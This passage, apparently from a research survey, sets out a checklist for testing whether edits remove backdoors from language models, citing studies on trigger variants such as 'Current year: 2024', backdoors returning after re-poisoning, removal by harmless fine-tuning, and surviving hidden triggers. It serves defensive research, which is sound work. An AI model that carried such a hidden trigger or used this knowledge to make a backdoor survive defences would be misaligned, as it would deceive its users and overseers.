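2. Performance without the trigger. Use the same prompts and the same judge, and measure KL divergence as well.
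3. General benchmarks. Include the ordinary version of the planted behaviour. After removing a refusal backdoor, for example, check that the model still refuses harmful requests.
4. New data. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that a backdoor trained on one set of harmful requests also worked on three others. A trigger that made a model call code safe also made it call things other than code safe. An edit tested only on the training task could miss this.
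5. Trigger variants. Reword the trigger, reorder it, move it and try related phrases. The replication's models also responded to phrases related in meaning to "Current year: 2024", but it didn't test whether the edits stopped those responses.
6. Further training. Fine-tune the edited model on harmless data and test the trigger again. Then add a few poisoned examples and see how quickly the backdoor returns.

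The last test can reveal differences between defences that don't show up in ASR measured right after an edit. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained defended versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text, on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. ASR was high again after as few as 50 examples with two pruning defences, but rose more slowly with a defence that removed directions from the weights. The paper presents this as evidence that pruning leaves the backdoor's structure in place. Some of the rise may be new learning, so it would be useful to compare these results with those from a model that never contained the backdoor.

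Ordinary further training can also remove a backdoor. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning on code did so even when the new data didn't include the trigger. In earlier work, backdoors had survived safety training, but that work measured attack success less strictly, by checking for a phrase. Stricter scoring makes removal look easier because a reply with a few changed words no longer counts as an attack, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

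*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found mixed results across 115 experiments. The researchers trained a harmless backdoor with a known trigger into models that already had a backdoor, hoping to displace the original. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training the model to ignore the new trigger removed almost all the rest. When they planted several backdoors together, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others. Eight survived, so it is worth looking for other triggers even after an edit removes a known backdoor.

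The main editing studies measured different parts of this checklist:

| Study | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | Negative words or toxicity | Word sentiment, toxicity and validation loss |
| Yu and colleagues | ASR | ASR when adding the vector |
| Independent replication | Exact-match ASR and answer quality | Answer quality after ablation |
| *SafeSeek* | ASR and ROUGE on two datasets | ROUGE and three general benchmarks |
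| Khilar | ASR | Accuracy |
| *Backdoor Collapse* | ASR for several backdoor types | Accuracy and general utility |
| Kim and colleagues | ASR for several attacks | KL divergence, general ability and safety |
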